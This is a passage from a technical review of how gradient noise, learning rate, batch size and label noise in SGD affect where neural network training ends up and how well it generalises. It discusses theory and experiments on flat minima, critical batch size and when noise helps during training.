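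In this proof, a larger learning rate η helps by increasing the noise in the weights, not by lengthening the steps. The algorithm adds Gaussian noise of fixed variance τ² to the full gradient, and weight decay of strength λ pulls the weights back towards zero. The accumulated noise in the weights then settles at a variance of about ητ²/(2λ). Li, Wei and Ma prove the same guarantee for a small learning rate throughout, provided that noise is added to the neurons' values before the activation function and stopped later in training. But the gradient noise in their proof is equally strong in every direction, and they leave batch noise to future work. Batch noise is weak on examples that the network already fits, so it might not prevent the network from learning the clean pattern for as long.

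A matching experiment used CIFAR-10 images and 7 × 7 pixel patches that the network could memorise but that were not linearly separable. About 20% of the training images had no patch, 16% were a patch alone, and 64% had both. The run with a large learning rate started at 0.1 and dropped to 0.004 at epoch 30 of 60, while the run with a small learning rate used 0.004 throughout. A third run used the small rate and added Gaussian noise before each activation layer, with almost no noise after epoch 30. All accuracies below are on images without patches.

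| Training method | Trained on patched data | Trained on 10,000 clean images | Trained on all clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large rate, then cut | 87.6% | 76% | 90% |
| Small rate | 69.9% | 65% | 83% |
| Small rate with early noise | 81.4% | not reported | not reported |

The network trained with a small learning rate did little better than one that had seen only the 10,000 images without patches, as the theory predicts. The large-rate network came close to its accuracy on the full clean dataset. Adding activation noise early in small-rate training closed about two thirds of the gap between them. Noise closed more of the gap on ordinary CIFAR-10 without patches, where accuracy was 84.9% with a small rate of 0.01, 89.7% with the small rate and noise, and 90.4% with the large rate, each from a single run. So noise can provide most of the benefit of a large learning rate. However, the experiments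 added noise to the activations and never varied the batch size, so they are only indirect evidence about gradient noise.

### A choice of valley that freezes

The annealing argument is closer to the popular claim. While the noise is strong, the weights can move between valleys, and they spend more time in flat ones because sharp ones are easier to escape. If the noise then falls quickly, the weights stay where they are. In the earlier example, the escape formula of Xie and colleagues gives about 12,700 steps to leave the sharp valley at a learning rate of 0.1, but more than 10²⁸ steps at 0.01. A tenfold cut in the learning rate, which is common in image training, would therefore effectively trap the weights in that valley.

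This argument requires barriers low enough for the weights to cross during the noisy phase but too high to cross afterwards. If the barriers were high from the start, the initial weights would determine the valley and early noise would be irrelevant. If they stayed low, or if a path without a barrier connected the solutions, noise late in training could still move the weights to a flatter region. An experiment by Damian and colleagues counts against the argument, because late label noise moved a network from a solution with only 48% test accuracy to one that generalised better.

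Yang and colleagues report some evidence for barriers. Their runs from identical starting weights ended in separate groups of low-loss solutions, and the loss rose along the straight line between the groups. However, this does not rule out a curved path around the barrier.

They also built a mathematical model in which one valley splits into two of equal depth and different curvature. The barrier between the two starts at zero, rises during training and then levels off. They assume this growth rather than derive it from a neural network. Both valleys also flatten during training, which weakens the noise because its strength increases with curvature. Hopping between the valleys therefore stops even if the learning rate and batch size stay constant.

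The model also explains how stronger noise can lead to flatter valleys, even though it weakens the preference for them at any fixed stage, as in the escape formula. If the flat valley has half the curvature of the sharp one and the odds of being in it are 28 to 1, doubling the noise at the same stage reduces the odds to about 6 to 1. But stronger noise also keeps the weights hopping between valleys for longer, until the barrier is higher and the preference is stronger again. According to the formula for freezing, the final odds grow as (η/B) to the power (γ − 1)/2, where γ is the ratio of the sharp valley's curvature to the flat valley's. In this example γ = 2, so doubling the noise raises the final odds from 28 to about 40.

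An experiment that removes the noise after a fixed number of epochs might cut the useful phase short at one temperature but not at another.

### Two phases of training with label noise

Label noise is easier to analyse than batch noise because it does not fade when the network fits the training examples. Two recent analyses track its effect throughout training and reach conflicting conclusions about when it helps.

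Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, study a very wide network that computes aᵀWx, where W holds the first-layer weights and a the second-layer weights. Each training step uses one example and adds +σ or −σ at random to its correct answer. Very wide networks can fit their data while each weight barely moves from its starting value, which theorists call the lazy regime. Networks trained in this regime usually generalise less well than those in the rich regime, where the weights move far enough to learn useful features.

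The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − O(1/m) for a network with m neurons, label noise drives every neuron out of the lazy regime by step

T₁ = 384 √(log m) / (σ²η²√m).

A single neuron with one weight per layer shows why. Its output is a·w, where w is the first-layer weight and a is the second-layer weight, and e is its error on the training label. One gradient step with learning rate η changes w to w − ηea and a to a − ηew, which multiplies the difference w² − a² by 1 − η²e². If the labels are clean and the network fits them, e goes to zero and the difference stops changing. With label noise of size σ, e stays near ±σ, so the difference keeps shrinking. At η = 0.1 and σ = 1, each step removes 1% of the difference, and about 460 steps remove 99% of it. In the wide network, each first-layer neuron starts with a weight vector of length about 1 and each second-layer weight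 starts close to zero, so reducing the difference means shrinking the first layer.

The weights shrink in Phase I. To test the cause, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues replaced the second-layer weights with values that switch at random between three small numbers and trained the first layer without noise, and the first layer still shrank. Phase II begins when all the weights are small, as if training had restarted from a tiny initialisation. The neurons then turn towards the true solution and grow until the network converges to it.

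This supports an early benefit, with some reservations. The proof uses noise-free gradient descent in Phase II, so the network does not need noise at that stage, but the proof does not compare early noise with the same noise added later. It also requires an extremely small learning rate, below 1/C⁹⁶ for a large constant C, which would be about 10⁻²⁹ even if C were only 2. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues did see the same shrinking in a practical image network trained on 64 CIFAR-10 images. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, random label flips raised test accuracy by about 1.5%.

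Huang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, reach a different conclusion about timing. Each of their training examples combines a signal that identifies the class with random values that are useless for new data but let the network memorise the example. The signal is weak, with a length relative to that of the random part of at most order 1/√n for n training examples. They train a two-layer network on all the examples at every step, so there is no sampling noise, and the only randomness during training comes from flipping each label with a small probability at each step.

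Huang and colleagues prove that ordinary gradient descent can make the training loss as small as desired, but its test error is at least 24%. With label flips, the training loss stays well above zero, but the test error is at most 2·exp(−Cd/n²) for some constant C. This bound is close to zero when the number of dimensions d is much larger than n².

Label noise makes little difference in the first phase. Signal and memorisation both grow exponentially, and memorisation grows faster until it dominates the network's output. Without label noise, the gradients then fade and the signal stops growing. When labels are noisy, each flipped label reduces memorisation, and by more when the network is more confident. At a flip rate of 0.1, the increases and decreases roughly balance when the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9. Memorisation then hovers around the level it has reached,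 while the signal, which all the examples share, keeps growing until it determines the network's prediction.

The benefit therefore comes after the network has memorised its data, and takes longer to appear than ordinary gradient descent takes to fit the training set. In this setting, stopping the noise when memorisation took over would have been too soon. The result covers only one activation function and a weak signal in very high dimensions, but it shows that theory does not always favour the early phase.

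### How strong the noise is early in training

The main difficulty for the early-noise claim is that gradients agree most at the start. An untrained network makes much the same mistakes on most examples, so most examples call for similar changes. Later, what remains to be learned differs from one example to the next. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, measured this with the gradient noise scale,

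noise scale = tr(Σ) / ‖G‖²,

where G is the full gradient, Σ is the covariance of the gradients of single examples and tr(Σ) is the sum of their variances over all the weights. For a batch of B examples, the average squared error of the gradient is tr(Σ)/B, so the noise scale divided by B is the ratio of noise to signal in one step. If the trace is 100 and the squared gradient norm is 1, the noise scale is 100, and a batch of 100 gives an error as large as the gradient itself. If the squared norm later falls to 0.01 and the trace does not change, the noise scale is 10,000.

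McCandlish and colleagues found this kind of growth in most of their tasks. On CIFAR-10, the noise scale was about 400 early in training and averaged 2,000 over the run. The corresponding figures were 4,000 and 30,000 on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, and 1,000 and 150,000 tokens for a language model (a token is a word or a piece of one).

From the CIFAR-10 figures, the squared noise at batch size 128 is about 3 times the squared signal at the start of training and 16 times on average. Noise partly cancels over successive steps while a steady gradient accumulates, so the signal overtakes the noise after about 3 steps at the start and about 16 later. By this measure, early training mostly follows the path of the full gradient.

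*OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) confirms the trend with measurements of the noise scale in 433 runs of image classifiers, language models and image generators. The noise scale rose as the loss fell, reaching as much as a million tokens in the language models. It was roughly the same for small and large models at the same loss. A badly chosen learning rate changed it by nearly a factor of ten, but well-tuned runs followed similar curves.

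Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured directly how large a batch could get before it slowed learning per token, without relying on the noise scale. They restarted two language models, with 1 and 7 billion weights, from saved points in training and tried several batch sizes from each. The largest harmless batch was close to zero at the start, grew quickly, and levelled off around 4,096 documents. The noise scale was several orders of magnitude lower than these values, and in the larger model it did not follow the same trend. The noise scale is therefore a poor guide to exact batch sizes, but the direct measurements also show that large batches are least useful early in training.

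According to *LIBRA* (2026), the developers of Llama 3 raised the batch size from 4 to 16 million tokens during training, and those of MiniMax-01 raised it from 16 to 128 million. These schedules put the most noise early, but their purpose is to save computation, since a small batch already gives a good enough gradient at that stage. *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* (2025) shows that, in a solvable model with a fixed budget of examples, increasing the batch size throughout training gives the lowest final test error. A schedule with the most noise early can therefore be best even if noise never helps, because noise does the least harm early in training.

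### Absolute and relative noise

A low noise scale early in training does not show that early noise has little effect on where the weights end up. The noise scale is a ratio, while the escape and penalty arguments depend on the absolute size of the noise and on the temperature. For example, if the trace falls from 100 to 1 while the squared gradient norm falls from 1 to 0.0001, the noise scale rises from 100 to 10,000 even though the noise is a hundred times weaker. Something like this happens when a network fits its training set almost perfectly.

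Gradient noise can also lower the noise scale. In the one-weight model, bouncing keeps the weight some way up the valley wall, where the gradient is larger. With η = 0.1 and B = 100, the noise scale is 900 in the valley of curvature 2 and 100 in the valley of curvature 10, although the noise variance is five times larger in the sharper valley. McCandlish and colleagues saw this effect in real networks: when they cut the temperature by a factor of 16 for a short stretch of training, the noise scale rose about 16-fold, then returned to roughly its old value when they restored the temperature. Part of the growth in noise scale during runs with a falling learning rate may therefore come from the schedule.

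Absolute noise might also start low. Fazla, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?*, measured the variance of batch gradients in untrained language models after moving the weights set distances from their starting values in random directions. The variance had a constant part and a part that grew as the distance raised to a power between 0.98 and 1.49, depending on model size. An image network behaved similarly. But training moves the weights in particular directions, not random ones, so the variance could change differently during a real run.

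The learning rate η may matter more than either measure. The random displacement per step has variance η²Σ/B, so with Σ and B fixed, cutting η from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the variance a hundred times smaller. Early noise can therefore move the weights furthest even while it is weakest relative to the gradient.

The noise scale also sums over all directions in weight space, and McCandlish and colleagues note that different components of the gradient can have very different noise scales. In Yang and colleagues' model, the loss slopes down only slightly on either side of the ridge between the two valleys just after they separate. A small amount of noise can then carry the weights across the ridge and determine which valley they enter, however strong the gradient is along the ridge.

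## Experiments comparing batch sizes with tuned learning rates

One way to test whether gradient noise improves generalisation is to train the same network with small and large batches and compare the test accuracies. The comparison is hard to interpret because a larger batch also needs a different learning rate and means fewer steps per epoch. From 2016 to 2020, researchers disagreed about how much of the small-batch advantage comes from these side effects and how much from the noise.

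### Large batches and sharp minima

Keskar and colleagues trained six networks on image and speech data with Adam, an optimiser that sets a separate step size for each weight. Each batch held either 256 examples or a tenth of the training set, which for CIFAR-10 is 5,000 images, and every run continued until the loss stopped improving. All six networks reached training accuracies above 98% with both batch sizes, but did worse on the test set when trained with the large batches. The gap was smallest for handwritten digits (98.0% against 97.8%) and largest for a deep network on CIFAR-100, small photographs in 100 classes (63.1% against 57.8%).

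A sharpness score based on the highest loss in a small box around the solution was roughly 9 to 220 times as high after large-batch training as after small-batch training. The small-batch runs also ended 3 to 10 times as far from their starting weights as the large-batch runs.

In another experiment, they trained a network for 100 epochs with batches of 256, saved the weights after every epoch, and started a new large-batch run from each saved point. Runs that started after only a few small-batch epochs reached solutions as sharp and inaccurate as those of ordinary large-batch runs, while runs that started later reached flatter, more accurate ones. This suggests that the first few epochs of noise are not enough to improve generalisation. It does not show that early noise matters more than late noise, because the later starting points had also had more small-batch training.

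Critics soon noticed that Keskar and colleagues had used the same learning rate for both batch sizes. On CIFAR-10 the large-batch runs took about a twentieth as many steps per epoch, without taking larger steps to compensate. When Keskar and colleagues added randomly flipped, rotated and shifted copies of the training images, the large batches came within 1.6 points of the small ones' test accuracy on two image networks and overtook them on the other two. The large-batch solutions were still sharp, so sharpness did little harm to test accuracy in these runs.

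### Too few steps

Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, attributed the worse generalisation of large-batch training to its smaller number of steps. They found that the distance of the weights from their starting point grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, at a broadly similar rate for all batch sizes. A large-batch run takes fewer steps in the same number of epochs, so it ends closer to the start. They argued that wide minima lie far from the start, and that reaching one of width d takes about exp(d) steps.

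They compared batches of 4,096 images with batches of 128 (256 for one network) and corrected the large-batch runs in three stages. They first multiplied the learning rate by the square root of the ratio of the batch sizes, about 5.7 for a 32-fold increase. They then changed batch normalisation, a common network component that rescales each neuron's values by their mean and spread over the batch. They computed these statistics over groups of 128 images instead of the whole batch, a method they call ghost batch normalisation. Finally, they gave the large-batch runs as many steps as the small-batch runs, which usually meant 32 times as many epochs. The table gives validation accuracies, measured on images that the gradient steps did not use.

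| Network and dataset | Small batch | Large batch | With higher learning rate | With ghost normalisation too | With equal steps too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-44, CIFAR-10 | 92.8% | 86.1% | 89.3% | 90.5% | 93.1% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 92.3% | 84.1% | 88.6% | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Shallow network, CIFAR-100 | 61.3% | 51.5% | 57.4% | 57.5% | 63.2% |
| Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 73.7% | 68.2% | 69.1% | 71.2% | 73.6% |

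Hoffer and colleagues concluded that large batches have no inherent generalisation problem, but their corrections preserved the random movement in each step. This movement has variance η²F/B, so multiplying the batch size B by 32 and the learning rate η by √32 leaves it unchanged. The corrected runs also took as many steps as the small-batch runs. The result is therefore compatible with a benefit from noise, and their explanation depends on random movement carrying the weights to distant minima. The large batch in these comparisons was only 4,096, and later experiments on networks with batch normalisation found problems mainly above that size.

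### Three training budgets

Comparisons of batch sizes differ in what they hold equal. On CIFAR-10, 200 epochs at batch size 1,024 take 9,765 steps.

- With equal epochs, a run at batch size 16,384 also gets 200 epochs, but only 610 steps. If it does worse, it may simply have trained too little.
- With equal steps, it gets 9,765 steps and sees the training set 3,200 times. It then has every chance to reach a low training loss, at 16 times the computing cost.
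- With an unlimited budget, each run continues until its test accuracy stops improving. This is fair to both batch sizes but rarely practical.

Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, argued that these budgets and poor tuning explain most of the disagreement. They trained 168,160 networks on 35 combinations of model, dataset and training algorithm. They tuned the learning rate, momentum and learning rate schedule separately for each batch size, usually trying 100 settings, and counted the steps needed to reach a fixed validation error.

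Doubling the batch size at first halved the number of steps needed. The saving began to shrink at a batch size between 16 and 8,192, depending on the task, and eventually disappeared. A larger batch never needed more steps than a smaller one. The best learning rates did not consistently grow in proportion to the batch size or to its square root, so a study that tunes the learning rate for one batch size and applies a rule to the others favours the one it tuned. The algorithm also mattered. Masters and Luschi had reported that the test accuracy of a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 fell once batches exceeded 16, when trained for equal epochs without momentum. Shallue and colleagues found the same limit for plain SGD, but a limit of 256 with a form of momentum.

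They also compared the best validation errors across batch sizes. Large batches reached lower error when all were trained for the same number of steps, and small batches did when all were trained for the same number of epochs. On two simple image datasets, where they trained almost until performance stopped improving, the remaining differences were small enough to be due to chance. They found no evidence that large batches degrade performance on new data.

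That conclusion needs two qualifications. First, counting steps to a fixed goal cannot reveal a gap above the goal. If the goal is 92% accuracy, two batch sizes that can reach 92.5% and 95% both pass. Second, Shallue and colleagues' own data contain a gap. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 (a 50-layer image network) with a batch above 16,384 could not reach the goal of 25% error within the budget until they added label smoothing, which trains the network to give slightly less confident answers. Label smoothing cut the error by up to one percentage point at large batches and had no visible effect at small ones. They read this as consistent with small-batch noise acting as a regulariser (something that limits overfitting) that other regularisers can replace. A stronger penalty on large weights and added Gaussian gradient noise had both failed to close the gap.

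### Noise-dominated and curvature-dominated training

Smith and colleagues used a distinction between two regimes to decide which batch sizes to compare.

Training with small batches is noise-dominated, meaning that gradient noise, rather than the curvature of the loss, determines the best learning rate. Two runs with the same temperature (the ratio of effective learning rate to batch size) and the same number of epochs should end with similar training losses and test accuracies, so the best learning rate grows in proportion to the batch size. In this regime, momentum gives no advantage over plain SGD at the same effective learning rate.

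When batches are large, the curvature of the loss limits the learning rate. Once the learning rate reaches this stability limit, each doubling of the batch size halves the temperature, the ratio of learning rate to batch size. Momentum helps because gradients along steep directions often flip sign between steps and partly cancel in the running sum, which keeps training stable at larger effective learning rates.

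Smith and colleagues tested this on a Wide-ResNet, a ResNet with extra neurons in each layer, trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. Without momentum, the best learning rate grew in proportion to the batch size up to about 512 and then stayed constant. Test accuracy was steady up to about 512 and fell at larger batch sizes, where momentum kept it higher. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet for 90 epochs behaved similarly, although each setting had only one run. With momentum, its accuracy was 77.0% at batch size 256 and 76.8% at 4,096, and without momentum it fell to 76.1%.

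The informative comparison is between a moderate batch and a very large one. Training both for the same number of epochs does not isolate the effect on generalisation, because the very large batch then does worse on the training set as well.

### The comparison at equal steps

Smith and colleagues therefore trained the Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 9,765 steps at every batch size. They used momentum, random crops and flips, and ghost batches of 64, which kept the noise from batch normalisation the same in every run. The learning rate stayed constant for the first half of training and then halved every twentieth of the run. For each batch size, they tried a grid of starting rates with 15 runs per rate, averaged the test accuracy of the best 12 runs at each rate, and reported the rate with the highest average. The epochs and temperatures in the table follow from these settings.

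| Batch size | Epochs | Final training loss | Test accuracy | Best effective learning rate | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 50 | 0.232 | 93.5% | 4 | 0.0156 |
| 1,024 | 200 | 0.107 | 94.5% | 8 | 0.0078 |
| 2,048 | 400 | 0.058 | 94.9% | 8 | 0.0039 |
| 4,096 | 800 | 0.025 | 94.7% | 16 | 0.0039 |
| 8,192 | 1,600 | 0.017 | 94.6% | 4 | 0.0005 |
| 16,384 | 3,200 | 0.019 | 92.5% | 32 | 0.0020 |
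| 32,768 | 6,400 | 0.039 | 89.9% | 32 | 0.0010 |

Test accuracy rose up to batch size 2,048, because runs with larger batches trained on more data in the same number of steps. It then stayed almost level up to 8,192 and dropped sharply beyond that. Too little training cannot explain the drop, because the training loss at 16,384 and 32,768 was lower than at 2,048. Too much training cannot explain it either, at least at 16,384, where shorter runs did no better. Earlier studies lacked this result, in which a large-batch run with a tuned learning rate and an equal number of steps fitted the training set better and the test set worse.

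One result, at batch size 8,192, does not fit the temperature explanation. The best learning rate there gives only a quarter of the temperature at 16,384, yet test accuracy was two points higher. If that learning rate is right, low temperature alone cannot have caused the drop in accuracy.

The gap is also not confined to enormous batches. Smith and colleagues repeated the test on other networks, again with equal steps within each comparison:

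| Network and task | Best batch size | Result there | Larger batch | Result there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet without batch normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 128 | 94.6% | 2,048 | 93.0% |
| Wider Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 2,048 | 80.2% | 8,192 | 78.1% |
| Wider Wide-ResNet without batch normalisation, CIFAR-100 | 128 | 79.4% | 2,048 | 74.2% |
| LSTM language model (perplexity, lower is better) | 64 | 81.7 | 256 | 92.2 |
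| Autoencoder on handwritten digits (error, lower is better) | 64 | 2.91 | 4,096 | 2.98 |

The LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time, generalised worse at a batch size of only 256, even though its training perplexity fell from 23.3 to 15.7. Without batch normalisation, the Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 could use only much smaller learning rates, so the stability limit took effect at smaller batch sizes, which fits the two-regime account. The autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct its input after compressing it through a narrow layer, hardly benefited from noise.

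### How well the result holds up

Smith and colleagues chose learning rates by test accuracy, which is normally a serious fault, but here it probably made the gap between batch sizes look smaller. The best of several noisy averages tends to overstate the true value, and the overstatement is larger where results vary more. The standard deviation was 0.6 to 0.7 points at the two largest batch sizes and about 0.1 at the others. Dropping the three worst of 15 runs also favours the more variable settings.

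The narrow tuning is a bigger concern. Smith and colleagues searched over the starting learning rate but fixed the momentum at 0.9 and the penalty on large weights at one value, and used one schedule. That schedule had no warm-up (a gradual increase of the learning rate at the start), which can make larger rates stable and so allow higher temperatures at large batches. Shallue and colleagues had found that the best momentum changes with batch size and that label smoothing especially helps large batches. Smith and colleagues limit their conclusions to the schedule and networks they used, and acknowledge that their claims might not hold for other schedules that work equally well.

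The experiment is therefore good evidence that, with a standard recipe, some networks generalise worse when the noise becomes very weak. It does not rule out that another recipe could make up for the missing noise. It also provides little evidence about differences among ordinary batch sizes in networks with batch normalisation. In those networks, test accuracy did not suffer when the batch size rose from 256 to 8,192, which cut the variance of the noise 32-fold.

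### The evidence on timing

These results don't show when the noise helps. The evidence for an early benefit comes from separate runs in which Smith and colleagues kept the batch size at 64 and varied the length of training from 50 to 6,400 epochs. For each length, they searched for the starting learning rate that gave the lowest training loss and the one that gave the highest test accuracy. Over this 128-fold increase in length, the best rate for training loss fell 16-fold. The best rate for test accuracy fell only twofold, and did not fall at all without batch normalisation.

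If gradient noise only hindered training, the best learning rate on both measures should be smaller in longer runs, because the extra steps make up for their smaller size. Smith and colleagues inferred that test accuracy depends on reaching a particular temperature, however long training lasts.

In these runs, the final learning rate was always 1/1,024 of the starting rate, so the preferred temperature could have mattered at the start or the end of training. They therefore tuned the two rates independently. The best starting rate for test accuracy fell very slowly as training got longer and was constant beyond 400 epochs, while the best final rate fell quickly. Compared with the rates that minimised training loss, those that maximised test accuracy started higher and ended lower. The best final rate also had much larger error bars, so its exact value seems to matter less.

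The learning rate stays at its starting value for half the run, so the "early" phase here is long. In a run of 6,400 epochs it lasts 3,200, which is 16 times the length of an ordinary run for this network. The experiment does not show whether the useful noise comes in the first ten epochs of that phase or the last thousand. It also does not show whether a fixed number of noisy epochs would be enough, because the noisy phase gets longer as the run does.

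A larger problem is that changing the learning rate changes more than the noise. *SGD with Large Learning Rates* (2026) proves that large steps can speed up training on data whose classes can be cleanly separated, even with full-batch training, which has no sampling noise. Faster training is unlikely to explain Smith and colleagues' result, since the learning rate that minimised training loss was lower than the one that maximised test accuracy. But a large learning rate could still have improved test accuracy through the stability limit, or by changing the order in which the network learned patterns.

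The pattern was similar in the LSTM language model but reversed in the autoencoder, where longer training worked best with a lower starting learning rate. At higher rates, the autoencoder began to overfit before the first cut in the learning rate, which came halfway through training. Smith and colleagues concluded that stopping early matters more than gradient noise for this network.

### When noise helps and when it hurts

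The benefit also depends on the network's initialisation and the amount of training data. Sclocchi, Geiger and Wyart (2023), in *Dissecting the Effects of SGD Noise in Distinct Regimes of Deep Learning*, trained networks on two-class problems, such as telling odd from even handwritten digits. They used the hinge loss, which is zero once the network gives the right answer by a set margin. They trained until the loss on every example was zero, so the comparison does not depend on a fixed training budget.

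The experiments varied the temperature through the learning rate, at small batch sizes, and also varied a factor α that multiplies the network's output. A large α puts the network in the lazy regime, where its weights barely move, and a small α puts it in the rich regime.

- In the rich regime, networks reached the lowest test errors, at a temperature that was a roughly constant fraction of the highest stable one.
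- In the lazy regime, a fully connected network on digits got slightly worse as the temperature rose and then improved just before training became unstable.
- A lazy convolutional network that separated animals from other objects in 1,024 CIFAR-10 images only got worse with more noise. With more training images, its error first rose and then fell.

The temperature at which noise began to affect the result fell as the training set size P grew, roughly as P^−0.5 in the lazy regime and with exponents between −0.5 and −0.9 in the rich regime. With an exponent of −0.5, four times as much data halves this temperature. Two studies that use the same network and temperature could therefore find different effects of noise just because one used more data.

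Sclocchi and colleagues found that batch noise can drive a network out of the lazy regime, much as label noise does in the theorem about wide linear networks. The weights moved further as the temperature rose, and test error began to improve once they had moved by about as much as their initial size, though it could get worse before then. Lowering α also takes a network out of the lazy regime, but it sometimes had the opposite effect on test error from raising the temperature, so noise is not interchangeable with a smaller initialisation.

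Their explanation concerns the end of training. Noise enlarges the weights in directions irrelevant to the task. The relevant weights must then grow as well to fit the examples nearest the boundary between the classes, so training takes longer. They confirmed this in a perceptron, a model with a single layer of weights, where they could measure the relevant and irrelevant weights separately. In a network trained on digits, adding training examples delayed when the training error reached zero but left the first part of the error curve unchanged. From this they concluded that a key effect of noise comes late in training.

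That conclusion conflicts with the early-noise claim, but their experiments do not test it directly, because they kept the learning rate constant and the noise lasted throughout every run. They inferred the late effect from how the weights and training times scale. Still, in some settings the noise may act at the end, when the network is fitting its hardest examples.

The experiments are harder to reconcile with the flatness claim, because the hinge loss is zero at the end of every run and all the solutions are flat by the usual measures. Differences in flatness therefore cannot explain the differences in test error. The power laws were the same with cross-entropy loss and early stopping. Sclocchi and colleagues leave open what determines whether noise helps or hurts.

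### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies still find that small batches generalise better, but the advantage is usually small, and few of the studies remove the old confounds. In *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026), a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 for 80 epochs reached 85.5% test accuracy at batch size 32 and 83.3% at 2,048, with 100% training accuracy at both sizes. But the smaller batch took 64 times as many steps. The learning rates also followed a rule instead of being tuned for each batch size, and gave the smaller batch about three times the temperature. The result is consistent with a benefit from gradient noise, but the experiment does not isolate that effect.

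*Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (2026) compares batch sizes at equal numbers of steps. It adapts CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, to new tasks using a few labelled images per class. Batches containing a quarter of the examples beat the full batch by 1.4 points on satellite images and by 1.0 point on textures, but the full batch was best on photographs of pets. Curvature fell by about 30% on the satellite images and barely changed on the textures, so the accuracy gain did not correspond closely to the change in flatness.

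Within the ordinary range of batch sizes, the differences nearly vanish. In *Muon in Vision Transformers* (2026), an image network trained with the Muon optimiser reached 81.0% at batch size 128 and 80.3% at 512, with the same number of plant photographs used for both. Without two of the usual data augmentations, both batch sizes gave 73.9%. *Noise-Adaptive Layerwise Learning Rates* (2025) tuned the learning rate for a small language model at each batch size from 8 to 64 and found almost the same validation loss throughout. The two-regime account predicts this, since tuning the learning rate can give small batches of different sizes the same temperature.

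The effect of large batches also depends on the optimiser. *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam–SGD Gap* (2026) reports that, for an image network trained on a large version of ImageNet, SGD gives better validation accuracy at small batch sizes and Adam does at large ones. Training loss followed the same trend, so much of SGD's disadvantage at large batches may come from slower optimisation rather than worse generalisation. *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) found the same dependence on batch size in language models. However, *Understanding the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Adam in Learning Neural Networks* (2025) shows by theory and experiment that large-batch Adam overfits in two-layer image networks, even with a penalty on large weights. It also notes that some modern image networks succeed with large batches despite this prediction.

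Even careful tuning can bias these comparisons. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) measured how much the loss rises when Adam's settings depart from their best values, for batches from 1 to 4,096. Errors in any setting raised the loss much less for small batches. A search with the same limited number of trials at each batch size will therefore tend to come closer to the best result for small batches, and part of any advantage measured for them may come from poorer tuning of large batches.

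None of these studies repeats the 2020 design, which combined a tuned learning rate at each batch size, an equal number of steps, and batches large enough to reach the stability limit. The evidence for a gap at very large batches therefore still comes mainly from the experiments of Smith and colleagues. The newer results do not contradict that evidence, but they give little reason to expect a noticeable difference among the batch sizes most people use.

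## Experiments that change the noise for part of training

A batch size of 64 makes the gradient noisier than a batch size of 4,096 at every step, so comparing whole runs cannot show when the noise matters. Smith and colleagues came closer to showing this by tuning the starting and final learning rates separately, but that also changed the length of the steps. A more direct test of early noise is to start every run from the same weights, keep the learning rate and the number of steps the same, and change the batch size at a chosen step.

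A full test needs four runs: one with noise throughout, one without noise, one with noise only up to a chosen step, and one with noise only after that step. Suppose test accuracy is 94% with noise throughout and 92% without it. If early noise alone gives 94% and late noise alone gives 92%, the benefit comes from early noise. If both give 94%, the network needs noise at some point, but the timing does not matter. If both give 93%, the benefit probably grows with the number of noisy steps. A result of 94% with early noise alone therefore does not show that timing matters, because late noise might have done as well.

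Noise in the last steps keeps the weights fluctuating around a minimum, so a run with late noise should end with a short low-noise period. Otherwise it may do worse only because its weights have not settled.

### Switching off the noise at successive checkpoints

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the early-noise half of this design at many switching points in *Transient Learning Dynamics Drive Escape from Sharp Valleys in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, another version of their work on freezing. They trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, using a batch size of 50 and a learning rate of 0.05. At selected steps they copied the weights and continued training the copy with full-batch gradient descent at the same learning rate. Full-batch descent has no randomness, so each copy ran down into the valley below it, and its endpoint identified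 that valley. They compared the endpoints at step 2,000 (100 epochs).

A copy made at step 20, the end of the first epoch, finished in a sharp region with a high test loss. Copies made later finished in flatter regions with lower test loss, up to a point after which the time of switching made no difference. Yang and colleagues measured flatness as the inverse of the geometric mean of the ten largest Hessian eigenvalues. In a linear fit across the copies, flatness accounted for about three quarters of the variation in test loss (R² = 0.76).

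To judge whether two endpoints were the same solution, Yang and colleagues compared the test images each network got wrong. Their similarity score is the number of images both networks misclassify, divided by the number at least one misclassifies. If two networks each make 100 mistakes and share 90, the score is 90/110, or 0.82. Comparing mistakes works better than comparing weights, because swapping two neurons changes the weights but not the function the network computes. Copies made early in training ended with low similarity to one another. The score rose for later copies and approached 1 around what Yang and colleagues call the freezing time.

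These results are good evidence that noise early in training affected which solution this network reached, and that the network did not need noise afterwards. The learning rate never changed, so neither the step length nor the stability limit can explain the differences between copies.

The evidence for jumps between valleys is weaker. The copies show that the destination changed as training went on, but not that the weights climbed over a ridge. If the valleys had not yet separated at step 20, a small sideways push could have changed the destination without any climbing. Yang and colleagues' two-valley model allows for this, since its barrier starts at zero height.

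The copies also all came from one reference run, so they are not independent tests of the link between flatness and test loss. Growing confidence is unlikely to explain that link, though. With the cross-entropy loss, more extreme outputs flatten the training loss of a network that classifies every training example correctly, but they raise its loss on the test images it misclassifies. In this experiment the flatter solutions had lower test loss.

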